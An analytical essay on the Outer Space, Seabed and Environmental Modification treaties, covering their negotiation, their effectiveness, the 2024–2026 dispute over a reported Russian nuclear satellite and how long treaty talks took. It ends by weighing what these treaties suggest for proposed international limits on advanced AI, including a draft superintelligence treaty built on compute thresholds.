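The papers largely support Myrdal on the question of credit. A study that Smith sent to the White House in March 1969 listed the political advantages of a seabed agreement. An agreement would help to "blunt criticism that the US is only interested in arms control for others" and give the Geneva committee a suitable subject. It could also reduce pressure for a complete ban on nuclear tests, much as Nepal's delegate later suspected. In another note that month, Smith called the seabed the only subject on the Geneva agenda that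 seemed negotiable.

Officials also hoped to head off the full demilitarisation that Moscow favoured. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach)*, Katzenbach told Nitze that an American proposal would give them some chance of steering the debate towards "an outcome we could live with".

The same study also gave security reasons, and nothing suggests they were insincere. Its drafters feared that seabed weapons would be hard to control and easy to misread. They also thought a less advanced country might use crude nuclear devices on the seabed for blackmail. But all these papers are American and show little about what the Soviet armed forces wanted.

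### Rain as a weapon

ENMOD's threshold allowed small-scale rainmaking, as the Pentagon had wanted, and the techniques the treaty clearly banned, such as artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, did not exist.

Yet the Pentagon had no measurable results from Indochina to show that rainmaking was worth protecting, and the Joint Chiefs still resisted any limits on it. Their objections are therefore a poor measure of a weapon's worth. They had also opposed ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, even though the defense secretary judged existing stocks sufficient for the arsenal he recommended.

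The United States may also have tried rainmaking outside Indochina. Juda notes that Lowell Ponte, a former Pentagon consultant, said that in 1969 and 1970 it had tried to make clouds drop their rain before they reached Cuba, to cause a drought. Pentagon sources denied it. If Ponte was right, the aim was to damage a whole country's harvest, and ENMOD would have banned such an attempt by one party to the treaty against another.

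A more useful restraint on environmental warfare came from outside the convention. In 1975 President Ford issued an executive order renouncing the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and immediately around American bases. American forces had sprayed herbicides over large parts of South Vietnam, so Ford was giving up a technique that commanders knew how to use and had wanted.

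### The case for banning unwanted weapons

Foster answered Wheeler in May 1968 with the usual argument for non-armament treaties, that a ban is easier to agree on before a weapon exists and has defenders. A year later the State Department told its diplomats that a seabed agreement might be impossible once deployments had started. On this view, governments can agree on such a ban because they have little interest in the weapon, so critics should expect to find that indifference in the files.

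This is a good reply to the complaint that the two sides gave up little in the treaties. But it does not show that the treaties were worth having, because a ban on something nobody will ever want is also easy to negotiate.

The better defence of the treaties is that interests change. Governments may come to want a weapon they once dismissed, because technology has made it cheaper or because an opponent has found an answer to their existing ones. Wheeler's argument against the seabed ban depended on this possibility. If he was right that the ocean floor might become valuable within 20 years, the treaty constrained both sides and Myrdal's complaint was not well founded; otherwise, the Pentagon gave up nothing by accepting it.

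A ban could also be aimed at other countries. At the 1968 meeting, Edward Wenk, a White House adviser on ocean policy, suggested that China might find a few crude seabed mines attractive, and that a treaty would help the United States win support for a response. Nitze answered that countries seldom lay mines in peacetime and that the treaty would be ineffective in wartime. The treaty did not bind China until 1991.

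### What would show that a ban had worked

As far as is publicly known, no country has put nuclear weapons on the seabed or left them in orbit. This record is equally consistent with the bans having worked and with their having been unnecessary. There is only indirect evidence of what governments would have done without the treaties, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

The best evidence that a treaty restrained either side would be a document in which planners wanted a banned weapon and superiors turned it down because of the treaty. A design that engineers changed to stay within the rules would be nearly as good. FOBS does not count as such a case, because it was designed before the Outer Space Treaty. The 1968 and 1969 papers predate the Seabed Treaty, so they can show that its opponents expected it to be a constraint, but not that it was one.

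France, which has not joined the Seabed Treaty, is still free to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, and China was free to put them in orbit until it joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1983. Neither is known to have done so, which suggests that the weapons were unattractive even without a ban. The evidence is not strong, because both countries had small arsenals for much of this time and because a country outside a treaty may still hesitate to be the first to do what most governments have renounced.

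A treaty's effect would be clearest if a party came to want what the treaty bans after joining. American intelligence analysts considered this possibility in 1968. They expected that a government that could no longer tolerate the seabed ban would renounce it openly, probably after preparing in secret, rather than cheat for long. Open withdrawal might therefore be a sign that a treaty is effective, because it gives other governments some warning. A party to the Outer Space Treaty must give a year's notice before leaving. No party has given notice, but one of the two states that drafted the treaty is now accused of preparing to break it.

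### The dispute over a Russian nuclear satellite

In February 2024 the United States disclosed an intelligence finding that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as "a new satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon". Attacking satellites is a different purpose from the one officials dismissed in the 1960s, when they considered whether a bomb in orbit could hit a city better than a missile could.

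Satellites have become much more important since then. More than 13,000 now operate in low orbit, and Western armed forces depend on them more than Russia's do. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), Russia has invested in anti-satellite weapons to keep its nuclear deterrent credible, and its planners see destroying American satellites as part of a wider nuclear war plan.

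A single nuclear explosion in space could do enormous damage. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime set off a 1.4-megaton warhead 250 miles up and disrupted electricity and radio in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away. *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026) describes a recent study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton that modelled a one-megaton explosion 300 miles above the South Atlantic. The Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from the blast, and satellites would pass through them repeatedly. The study found that about 98 per cent of the modelled satellites could fail within a week. German media reported another estimate, that a third of satellites in low orbit would fail within hours or days. In either case, the failed satellites would include some belonging to Russia and its partners.

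#### The votes of 2024

On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution from the United States and Japan. The vote was 13 to 1, with China abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race*, the resolution would have affirmed that parties must comply with the Outer Space Treaty, including its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and called for further measures against an arms race in space.

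Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said the resolution did not go far enough and was meant to "camouflage" the West's lack of interest in keeping all weapons out of space. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to ban all weapons there, but it received only seven of the nine votes it needed, with seven against. Kuramitsu (2024) reports in *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty* that Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, recalled President Putin's public statement that Russia had no intention of deploying nuclear weapons in space. Sullivan said Russia would not have vetoed the resolution if this were true.

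Sullivan's inference is hasty, because governments often block resolutions to deny an opponent a diplomatic success. Nebenzia's explanation is also unsatisfactory, because the resolution mostly restated a duty Russia already had, and Russia could have voted for it and still argued for a wider ban.

On 20 May the Council rejected a Russian text covering all weapons in space, again by seven votes to seven (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*). The United States voted against it. Within a month, each government had rejected the other's proposal. Moscow proposed the broader ban and Washington the narrower one, much as they had over the seabed in 1969.

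#### The position in late 2026

The allegation became more urgent in November 2026, when German media reported that the satellite, called Sputnik-S, had been ready near Moscow for several years. According to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026), intelligence agencies warned early that month that Russia could launch it within 60 days, and the German military's space command thought it could reach orbit as early as December. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had repeated the American assessment in October.

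German officials would not confirm the reports. A government spokesman told journalists that Berlin took them "very seriously" (Cook, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, 2026), but the government also warned against excessive nervousness (Märkische Oderzeitung, *Atomwaffe im All?*, 2026).

Russia denies all the accusations. Its embassy in Berlin called them unfounded and part of a propaganda campaign. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the reports contained so many anonymous claims that they were hardly worth taking seriously.

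Some independent experts are sceptical too. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, told Cole that the evidence for anything nuclear was "extremely thin". The United States has linked the programme to Cosmos-2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022, officially to test equipment under radiation. Podvig said that American officials eventually acknowledged there was nothing nuclear aboard. He added that earlier reports had described Sputnik-S as a delayed second satellite in the same series. He also thought that keeping a weapon in orbit was a poor way to attack satellites.

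A launch might not show whether Russia had broken the treaty. The treaty bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, so Russia is allowed to develop the satellite on the ground and could orbit it without a warhead, just as the Soviet Union could test FOBS in 1967. No other country has a right to inspect the satellite, so governments would have to rely on intelligence that they might be unwilling to publish.

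If Russia puts a warhead in orbit, Myrdal's charge will no longer hold for space, because a party will have wanted the banned weapon enough to break the treaty. The ban will also have failed to stop a determined government. If Russia never does, the treaty will deserve only some of the credit, since the damage to Russia's own satellites is a strong deterrent and the American assessment may be wrong. Russian officials say they are complying with the treaty, and they have not claimed a right to put nuclear weapons in orbit or given notice that they are leaving, which is a modest sign that the rule still matters.

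## How long each treaty took, compared with broader negotiations

The Outer Space Treaty took six months from first draft to approval by the General Assembly, the Seabed Treaty took 21 months, and ENMOD took a little over two years. Counted in roughly the same way, the Moon Agreement, the 1982 law-of-the-sea convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention took between seven and ten years. The first three treaties were faster at least as much because of what they left out as because two superpowers drafted them.

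The figures in brackets are days since the step above.

| | Outer Space Treaty | Seabed Treaty | ENMOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 16 June 1966 | 18 March 1969 | 24 September 1974 |
| Superpowers agree on a text | 8 December 1966 (175) | 7 October 1969 (203) | 21 August 1975 (331) |
| Assembly approves it | 19 December 1966 (11) | 7 December 1970 (426) | 10 December 1976 (477) |
| Opens for signature | 27 January 1967 (39) | 11 February 1971 (66) | 18 May 1977 (159) |
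| Enters into force | 10 October 1967 (256) | 18 May 1972 (462) | 5 October 1978 (505) |
| First draft to Assembly approval | 186 days | 629 days | 808 days |
| First draft to entry into force | 481 days | 1,157 days | 1,472 days |

The 175 days for the Outer Space Treaty consist of the 14 days left in June 1966, 31 in July, 31 in August, 30 in September, 31 in October, 30 in November and 8 in December. The 477 days for ENMOD include 29 February 1976.

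Some of these dates could have been chosen differently. President Johnson announced the space treaty on 8 December, but the negotiators may have finished a week or so earlier. The ENMOD count could start at the Moscow summit of 3 July 1974, 414 days before the identical drafts, but nobody had tabled a text by the time of the summit.

It is fairer to time the superpowers from the point when each had its own draft. In the space talks, both had one on the first day. In the seabed talks, the American draft came 65 days after the Soviet one, and the joint draft followed 138 days later. The Americans presented their ENMOD draft in the round of talks that began on 24 February 1975, at most 178 days before the two governments submitted identical texts. In all three cases, they took less than six months to turn two drafts into one.

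The negotiators spent most of that time apart. The three rounds of talks on the Environmental Modification treaty lasted 20 days in total, including weekends, and the Legal Subcommittee's two sessions on outer space in 1966 covered 29 days.

The next phase was slower for the Seabed and ENMOD treaties. In Geneva, the other governments began amending each text only after the superpowers had agreed on it, and approval took another 14 months for the Seabed Treaty and nearly 16 for ENMOD. For the Outer Space Treaty, the 11 days before the Assembly's vote were little more than a formality, because the other members of the Subcommittee had already proposed their changes during the 175 days.

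The Outer Space Treaty, which began as two rival texts before a committee, took the least time, and the Environmental Modification Convention, which the superpowers had settled most fully in private, took the longest. Three cases are too few to show that private drafting slows a treaty down, and the space negotiators had a head start because the 1963 resolutions already contained much of their text. But the figures don't support the idea that settling a text in private first saves time overall.

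### The same count for three slower treaties

The next table shows the approximate time from an early draft to approval of the final text, and then from an earlier starting date that a historian could reasonably choose.

| | Draft | Final text | Time taken | Earlier starting point | Time from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | December 1966 | 6 months | Western inspection proposal, August 1957 | 9 years 4 months |
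| Seabed Treaty | March 1969 | December 1970 | 1 year 9 months | Pardo's proposal, August 1967 | 3 years 4 months |
| ENMOD | September 1974 | December 1976 | 2 years 3 months | Moscow summit, July 1974 | 2 years 5 months |
| Moon Agreement | June 1970 | December 1979 | 9 years 5 months | Argentine working paper, June 1969 | 10 years 6 months |
| Law-of-the-sea convention | 1975 | April 1982 | About 7 years | Pardo's proposal, August 1967 | 14 years 8 months |
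| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1984 | September 1992 | 8 years 5 months | Geneva committee's agenda, August 1968 | 24 years |

The count is not perfectly uniform across treaties. For the Moon Agreement, it starts with Argentina's draft on resources; starting with the broader Soviet draft of June 1971 would shorten the total by almost a year. *Study of the drafting history of the Moon Agreement* (Marboe, 2019) is the source for Argentina's working paper of 1969 and also lists the American draft of 1966 as a forerunner. For chemical weapons, governments had submitted several draft conventions before 1984, but the American draft of that year became the basis of the final text.

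The law-of-the-sea conference had no draft to work from when its main work began in Caracas in 1974. Treves, in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, explains that the chairmen of its main committees began writing "negotiating texts" in 1975 and revised them as delegates reached agreement. Delegates then proposed amendments to these texts, much as the Geneva committee's members did with the superpowers' drafts. The conference still needed seven more years, so working from a single text cannot by itself explain why the Geneva treaties were finished so quickly.

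Treves attributes the length to how the conference made decisions. Delegates aimed for consensus on a package in which each country could accept unwelcome articles because it gained more elsewhere. The package had to offer enough to coastal, landlocked and island states, and to countries that mined on land the same metals found on the seabed. By 1981 most of the text had general support, but the new Reagan administration objected to the rules on seabed mining. The conference voted 130 to 4 in favour on 30 April 1982, with 17 abstentions.

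The convention opened for signature that December and entered into force almost 12 years later, on 16 November 1994. The International Seabed Authority's *The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea at 40* gives this date, but Treves incorrectly gives 14 November.

### Moving the starting date

The Outer Space Treaty took the least time of the six treaties if the count starts with a draft treaty. If the count starts with the Western proposals of 1957, it took almost three times as long as the Seabed Treaty and only about a year less than the Moon Agreement.

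The text of the Outer Space Treaty took four and a half years, counting from the Soviet draft declaration of June 1962, much of which reached the treaty. The start could also be dated to 1957 or June 1966, but the inspection proposals of 1957 were very different from the treaty of 1966, and the drafting in June 1966 built on earlier work.

The Seabed Treaty has a similar but smaller problem. FAS describes "more than two years of negotiation", which is longer than the 629 days counted from the first draft. That description fits a start in the summer of 1968, when President Johnson referred the subject to Geneva.

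Governments therefore took six months to turn principles they had already agreed on into the binding articles of the Outer Space Treaty. That figure is a poor guide to how long it takes to agree on the principles.

### Two promises from one summit

Chemical weapons are the best test of whether joint drafting by the superpowers is fast, because the United States and the Soviet Union also tried it for a chemical weapons ban. At the 1974 Moscow summit, where they announced the ENMOD talks, they also agreed to work on a joint proposal for that ban, according to a chronology from FAS. Both proposals were meant for the Geneva committee. When the two countries submitted identical ENMOD drafts there in August 1975, the Yugoslav chairman of that day's meeting said he hoped a "joint initiative" on chemical weapons would follow the next year.

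Bilateral talks on chemical weapons in the late 1970s and early 1980s failed to achieve a breakthrough, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI's fact sheet *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Negotiators agreed on a final text 18 years after the summit. The same two governments had made both promises at that summit, so the difference in time must lie mainly in the subject.

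Chemical weapons had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, and both superpowers had stockpiles. Unlike ENMOD, a chemical weapons ban required them to declare and destroy their stockpiles and to let inspectors into military sites and private chemical plants.

Verification took up much of the time. In April 1984, US Vice President George Bush presented a draft with systematic on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union immediately dismissed. Moscow did not accept mandatory inspections of suspected states until August 1987. Negotiators then had to work out whether inspectors could examine a factory without disrupting it or exposing trade secrets. The United States tested this at a private American plant in February 1989, and other countries held their own trials.

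Superpower agreement still mattered at the end of the negotiation. In June 1990 the two governments signed an accord on destroying their own chemical weapons, and the Geneva conference completed its text 27 months later. But others wrote the final compromise. Australia offered a complete text in March 1992, and Adolf von Wagner, the conference's German chairman for chemical weapons, put forward another in June. The members agreed on a 190-page draft on 3 September, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached* (1992).

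The same committee also moved faster on biological weapons, which governments did not much want, than on chemical weapons, which they had. The Geneva talks originally covered both, but governments separated them because many believed that biological weapons had only "limited military utility", as SIPRI puts it. The biological weapons convention, which had no verification measures, opened for signature in April 1972, less than three years after Britain's first draft. The chemical weapons convention opened in January 1993.

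### Failed talks and the research on delay

Comparing only finished treaties leaves out the talks that produced none. The superpowers' joint proposal on chemical weapons never appeared, so a table of successful drafts omits it. Counting it as a negotiation of at least ten years without a result would make the superpowers' average negotiating time much longer.

Such failures are common in other fields. Konken and Lee (2020), in *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs*, found that 19 of 61 American attempts to negotiate bilateral investment treaties had failed. The failed investment and trade talks in their study together took 1,137 months.

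The subjects of the three quick treaties were also selected before drafting began, and a government that picks easy subjects for joint drafting will appear to draft quickly. American officials, for example, chose the seabed partly because it looked like the one subject on the Geneva agenda that they could settle.

Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, complained that systematic work on negotiating times was "seriously lacking" and assembled data on 170 agreements to help fill the gap. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 negotiations and found that when an intergovernmental organisation rather than a government made the first proposal, talks were longer on security but shorter on other subjects. This fits the view that governments should lead on security, but it doesn't compare powerful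 governments with weaker ones such as Malta and Argentina.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, argued that governments have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect a deal to last a long time. Bearce and colleagues (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested this on a random sample of agreements. Those with no fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term.

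None of the three superpower treaties has an expiry date, so by this finding they should have been slow to negotiate. They were not, most likely because the terms required each side to give up so little that there was not much to hold out for. Consistent with this, *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* found that trade agreements with more extensive commitments took significantly longer to negotiate and ratify.

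The number of countries negotiating also affects how long talks take. The first round of world trade talks had 23 participants and took six months, according to VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, and later rounds grew longer as more countries joined. This helps explain the length of the law-of-the-sea conference, which was open to every state. It explains less about the length of the chemical weapons talks, where 39 countries agreed on the final text, compared with the 31 members of the committee that negotiated ENMOD.

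### What the speed cost

Drafting the treaties between themselves led the superpowers to leave things out, most visibly on verification. They took only part of Canada's plan for the seabed and refused Sweden's proposal on the veto in ENMOD investigations. Accepting either in full would have required them to reopen what they had agreed with each other. The chemical weapons negotiators spent years on such questions and agreed on inspectors whom a suspected state may not turn away.

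The effect on membership is less clear. The Outer Space Treaty, the quickest of the six, has more parties than ENMOD, which took over four times as long to reach approval. Among the slow treaties, the law-of-the-sea convention has about ten times as many parties as the Moon Agreement. The Outer Space Treaty received the five ratifications it needed within 256 days of opening for signature, while the Moon Agreement, which needed the same number, took more than four and a half years.

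Of these treaties, only ENMOD may have fewer members because it was negotiated in haste. The extra year that Mexico sought would have brought the total to a little over three years, less than half the time any of the slow treaties took. It might have persuaded some of the governments that wanted more time to join, but it would not have removed the threshold unless the superpowers had changed their minds.

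Leaving out strong verification probably saved time without attracting many members. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, examined 128 arms control agreements and found no significant link between how intrusive a treaty's verification was and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. If anything, signatories were slightly more likely to ratify treaties with more verification. This measure leaves out governments that never signed, but 162 states had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires inspections, by the time it entered into force, while only 48 ever signed ENMOD.

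## What the comparison with early limits on AI can bear

Recent proposals for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly modeled on agreements with stronger verification, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. When they mention the Outer Space Treaty, they usually do so in passing.

### Who cites these treaties, and for what

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a paper on how AI developers can support their claims with evidence, counts the bans on weapons of mass destruction in space and on weapons on the Moon among the successes of arms control. It also lists chemical weapons and land mines, which armies had used on a large scale, so it makes no separate case for banning a weapon in advance. It leaves out the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD. The paper also argues that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

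One of the most detailed recent proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty against superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

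Scher and colleagues use the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as their precedent for stopping a dangerous technology in advance. They point out that it bans using or transferring such lasers but not testing them. ENMOD has a similar gap because the superpowers dropped the Soviet proposal to ban research. Scher and colleagues cite the Outer Space Treaty only to note that a party must give a year's notice before leaving and that states have written new treaties instead of amending it.

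The draft also gives two leading states the main role. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, "to be later joined by other nations". This resembles what the superpowers did in Geneva, but Scher and colleagues base their case on present conditions rather than that precedent. They argue that no agreement could work without the two countries because they lead in AI. They expect nearly all other states to follow because of American and Chinese influence. Members could keep large clusters of AI chips under supervision, while countries that stayed out might face sanctions.

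Other governments would probably resist some of these terms, as Canada and Pakistan did in the seabed talks when they opposed the nuclear powers' veto over amendments. Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone, while other members could only make recommendations.

Much of the other research focuses mainly on nuclear agreements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats nuclear policy as a satisfactory template and cites the American–Soviet treaties on missiles and missile defences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for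 AI from the nuclear field. It does not discuss any of the three treaties, although two of them keep nuclear weapons out of particular places.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed how eight agreements or regimes provide for their own end, but did not include the Outer Space, Seabed or Environmental Modification treaties. These would have added little, because a ban on bombs in orbit can last indefinitely, while governments would want to relax a limit on AI once researchers knew how to build advanced systems safely. Finke found that none of the surveyed treaties has specific criteria for ending it entirely, and recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit.

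Finke would also let a member leave at four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre. A member could then respond in time if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice.

### Comparing the technologies

| | The three treaties | Limits on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist yet? | Mostly not; rainmaking was the main exception | General-purpose AI is in wide use; superintelligence does not exist |
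| Commercial value | None in the banned weapons | High, often in the same systems that carry the risk |
| Who builds it? | Governments and their contractors | Mainly private companies |
| How would others see a breach? | By tracking satellites, watching work at sea or investigating damage | By finding data centres and checking what the chips are doing |
| How many states could do it? | A few | Two leaders, with others some way behind |
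| Can one sentence state the limit? | Yes for space and the seabed; ENMOD needed agreed definitions | Yes for an amount of computing; not yet for dangerous abilities |

Because AI is already in wide use, a ban agreed in advance could cover only systems that nobody has built. The MIRI draft goes further and would prohibit anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that limit. Scher and colleagues compare this part of their plan to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of warships. The space and seabed treaties are no guide to this part, because they did not require anyone to stop an existing activity on that scale.

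Commercial value makes AI harder to regulate than the ocean floor. The superpowers could leave minerals out of the Seabed Treaty because placing missile launchers on the seabed and mining it are separate activities. The MIRI draft tries a similar separation by allowing people to keep using existing models and to develop specialised ones, such as those for medicine or self-driving cars. But companies also make money from general-purpose models, and the draft would stop them from training more powerful ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The Moon Agreement is a discouraging precedent, since its clause on resources was probably the main reason the superpowers stayed out.

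The Outer Space Treaty is more useful for thinking about private builders, because it makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. But it did not require governments to close down a profitable line of business. An AI treaty would need national laws to do that, and Scher and colleagues cite the American law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms.

#### Detecting a breach

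Radar can track a satellite without revealing whether it carries a warhead, and data centres present much the same problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with about 10,000 leading AI chips from its size, heat and electricity use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Even at a known site, outside measurements give only clues about whether the chips are running an old model or training a new one. The draft therefore allows inspectors inside, which the United States refused to accept on the seabed.

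The draft nevertheless repeats a weakness of ENMOD. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site at short notice only if every member of the Executive Council agreed, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Sweden made the same complaint in 1976 about the veto in the UN Security Council. The draft partly compensates with continuous monitoring of declared sites, protection for whistleblowers and a role for national intelligence agencies.

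Countries outside the agreement would also matter more. France and China stayed out of Cold War treaties for years without defeating the treaties' purpose, but a single outsider could defeat a treaty against superintelligence by building it. Finke assumed in July 2026 that American models were around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expected the next competitor to catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped.

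#### Stating the limit

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is easy to state, and governments know what a nuclear weapon is. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", an ability nobody could safely test. The draft limits computing instead, because researchers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before they train it. Finke also prefers a limit on computing for now, since nobody has defined levels of ability in a way that developers could not get around.

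This improves on ENMOD in one respect. A government can count the operations before training starts, but the size of an artificial flood becomes clear only afterwards.

Unlike the Seabed Treaty's 12-mile line, a limit on computing operations needs repeated revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Over five years it would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would then need about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the 10²² at which the draft's monitoring begins. For this reason the draft also restricts research and allows a technical body to change the limits, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

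### US–China talks in late 2026

News reports from late 2026 describe repeated talks between the United States and China on AI, but no detailed limits. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed guardrails earlier in the year without signing anything, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The two countries held their first AI dialogue shortly before the leaders met in Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At that summit, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that they agreed only to continue the dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. In Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum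 guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

Vague summit statements have led to very different results. The Moscow summit of 1974 led to identical drafts on environmental modification, but not to the promised joint proposal on chemical weapons.

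### What each side would have to give up

Supporters of early limits on AI can draw encouragement from the three treaties. The superpowers negotiated the Outer Space Treaty during the Vietnam War, when they had little trust in each other. Scher and colleagues argue for acting early, as did the American officials who favoured a seabed ban in 1968. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, and by then more chips will have spread around the world.

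*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, gives a different example of swift action, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol is a closer precedent in one way, because companies were already selling the chemicals. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and general-purpose AI has no obvious substitute.

Sceptics can reply that the Cold War treaties required little sacrifice, since neither superpower is known to have given up a weapon it had firm plans to deploy. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their proposal, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. Hatz's review also describes a lack of international consensus about AI's risks.

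The review includes a study by Boudreaux and colleagues of two attempts to control nuclear weapons. They conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar basis exists for AI yet.

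How far the three treaties support a ban on superintelligence therefore depends on whether governments think building it would benefit them. MIRI argues that no state would benefit from building a machine it could not control. If both governments believed this, they might treat superintelligence as they treated bombs in orbit, which looked dangerous and not very useful. If either expected to control it, superintelligence would be more like the missile submarines that the Seabed Treaty did not restrict. The history of the treaties does not show which belief is correct.

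The comparison works better for narrow promises about military uses. Scher and colleagues mention a 2024 agreement between the United States and China to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. Such a promise is short and has almost no commercial cost, although it would be hard to verify. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins with a similar promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure channels and tell each other about major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test how to verify them, and other countries would join later.

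The earlier record is mixed on whether small steps lead to larger ones. The General Assembly's 1963 resolutions led to a binding space treaty, but the Seabed Treaty's promise of further talks has not led to a wider ban.
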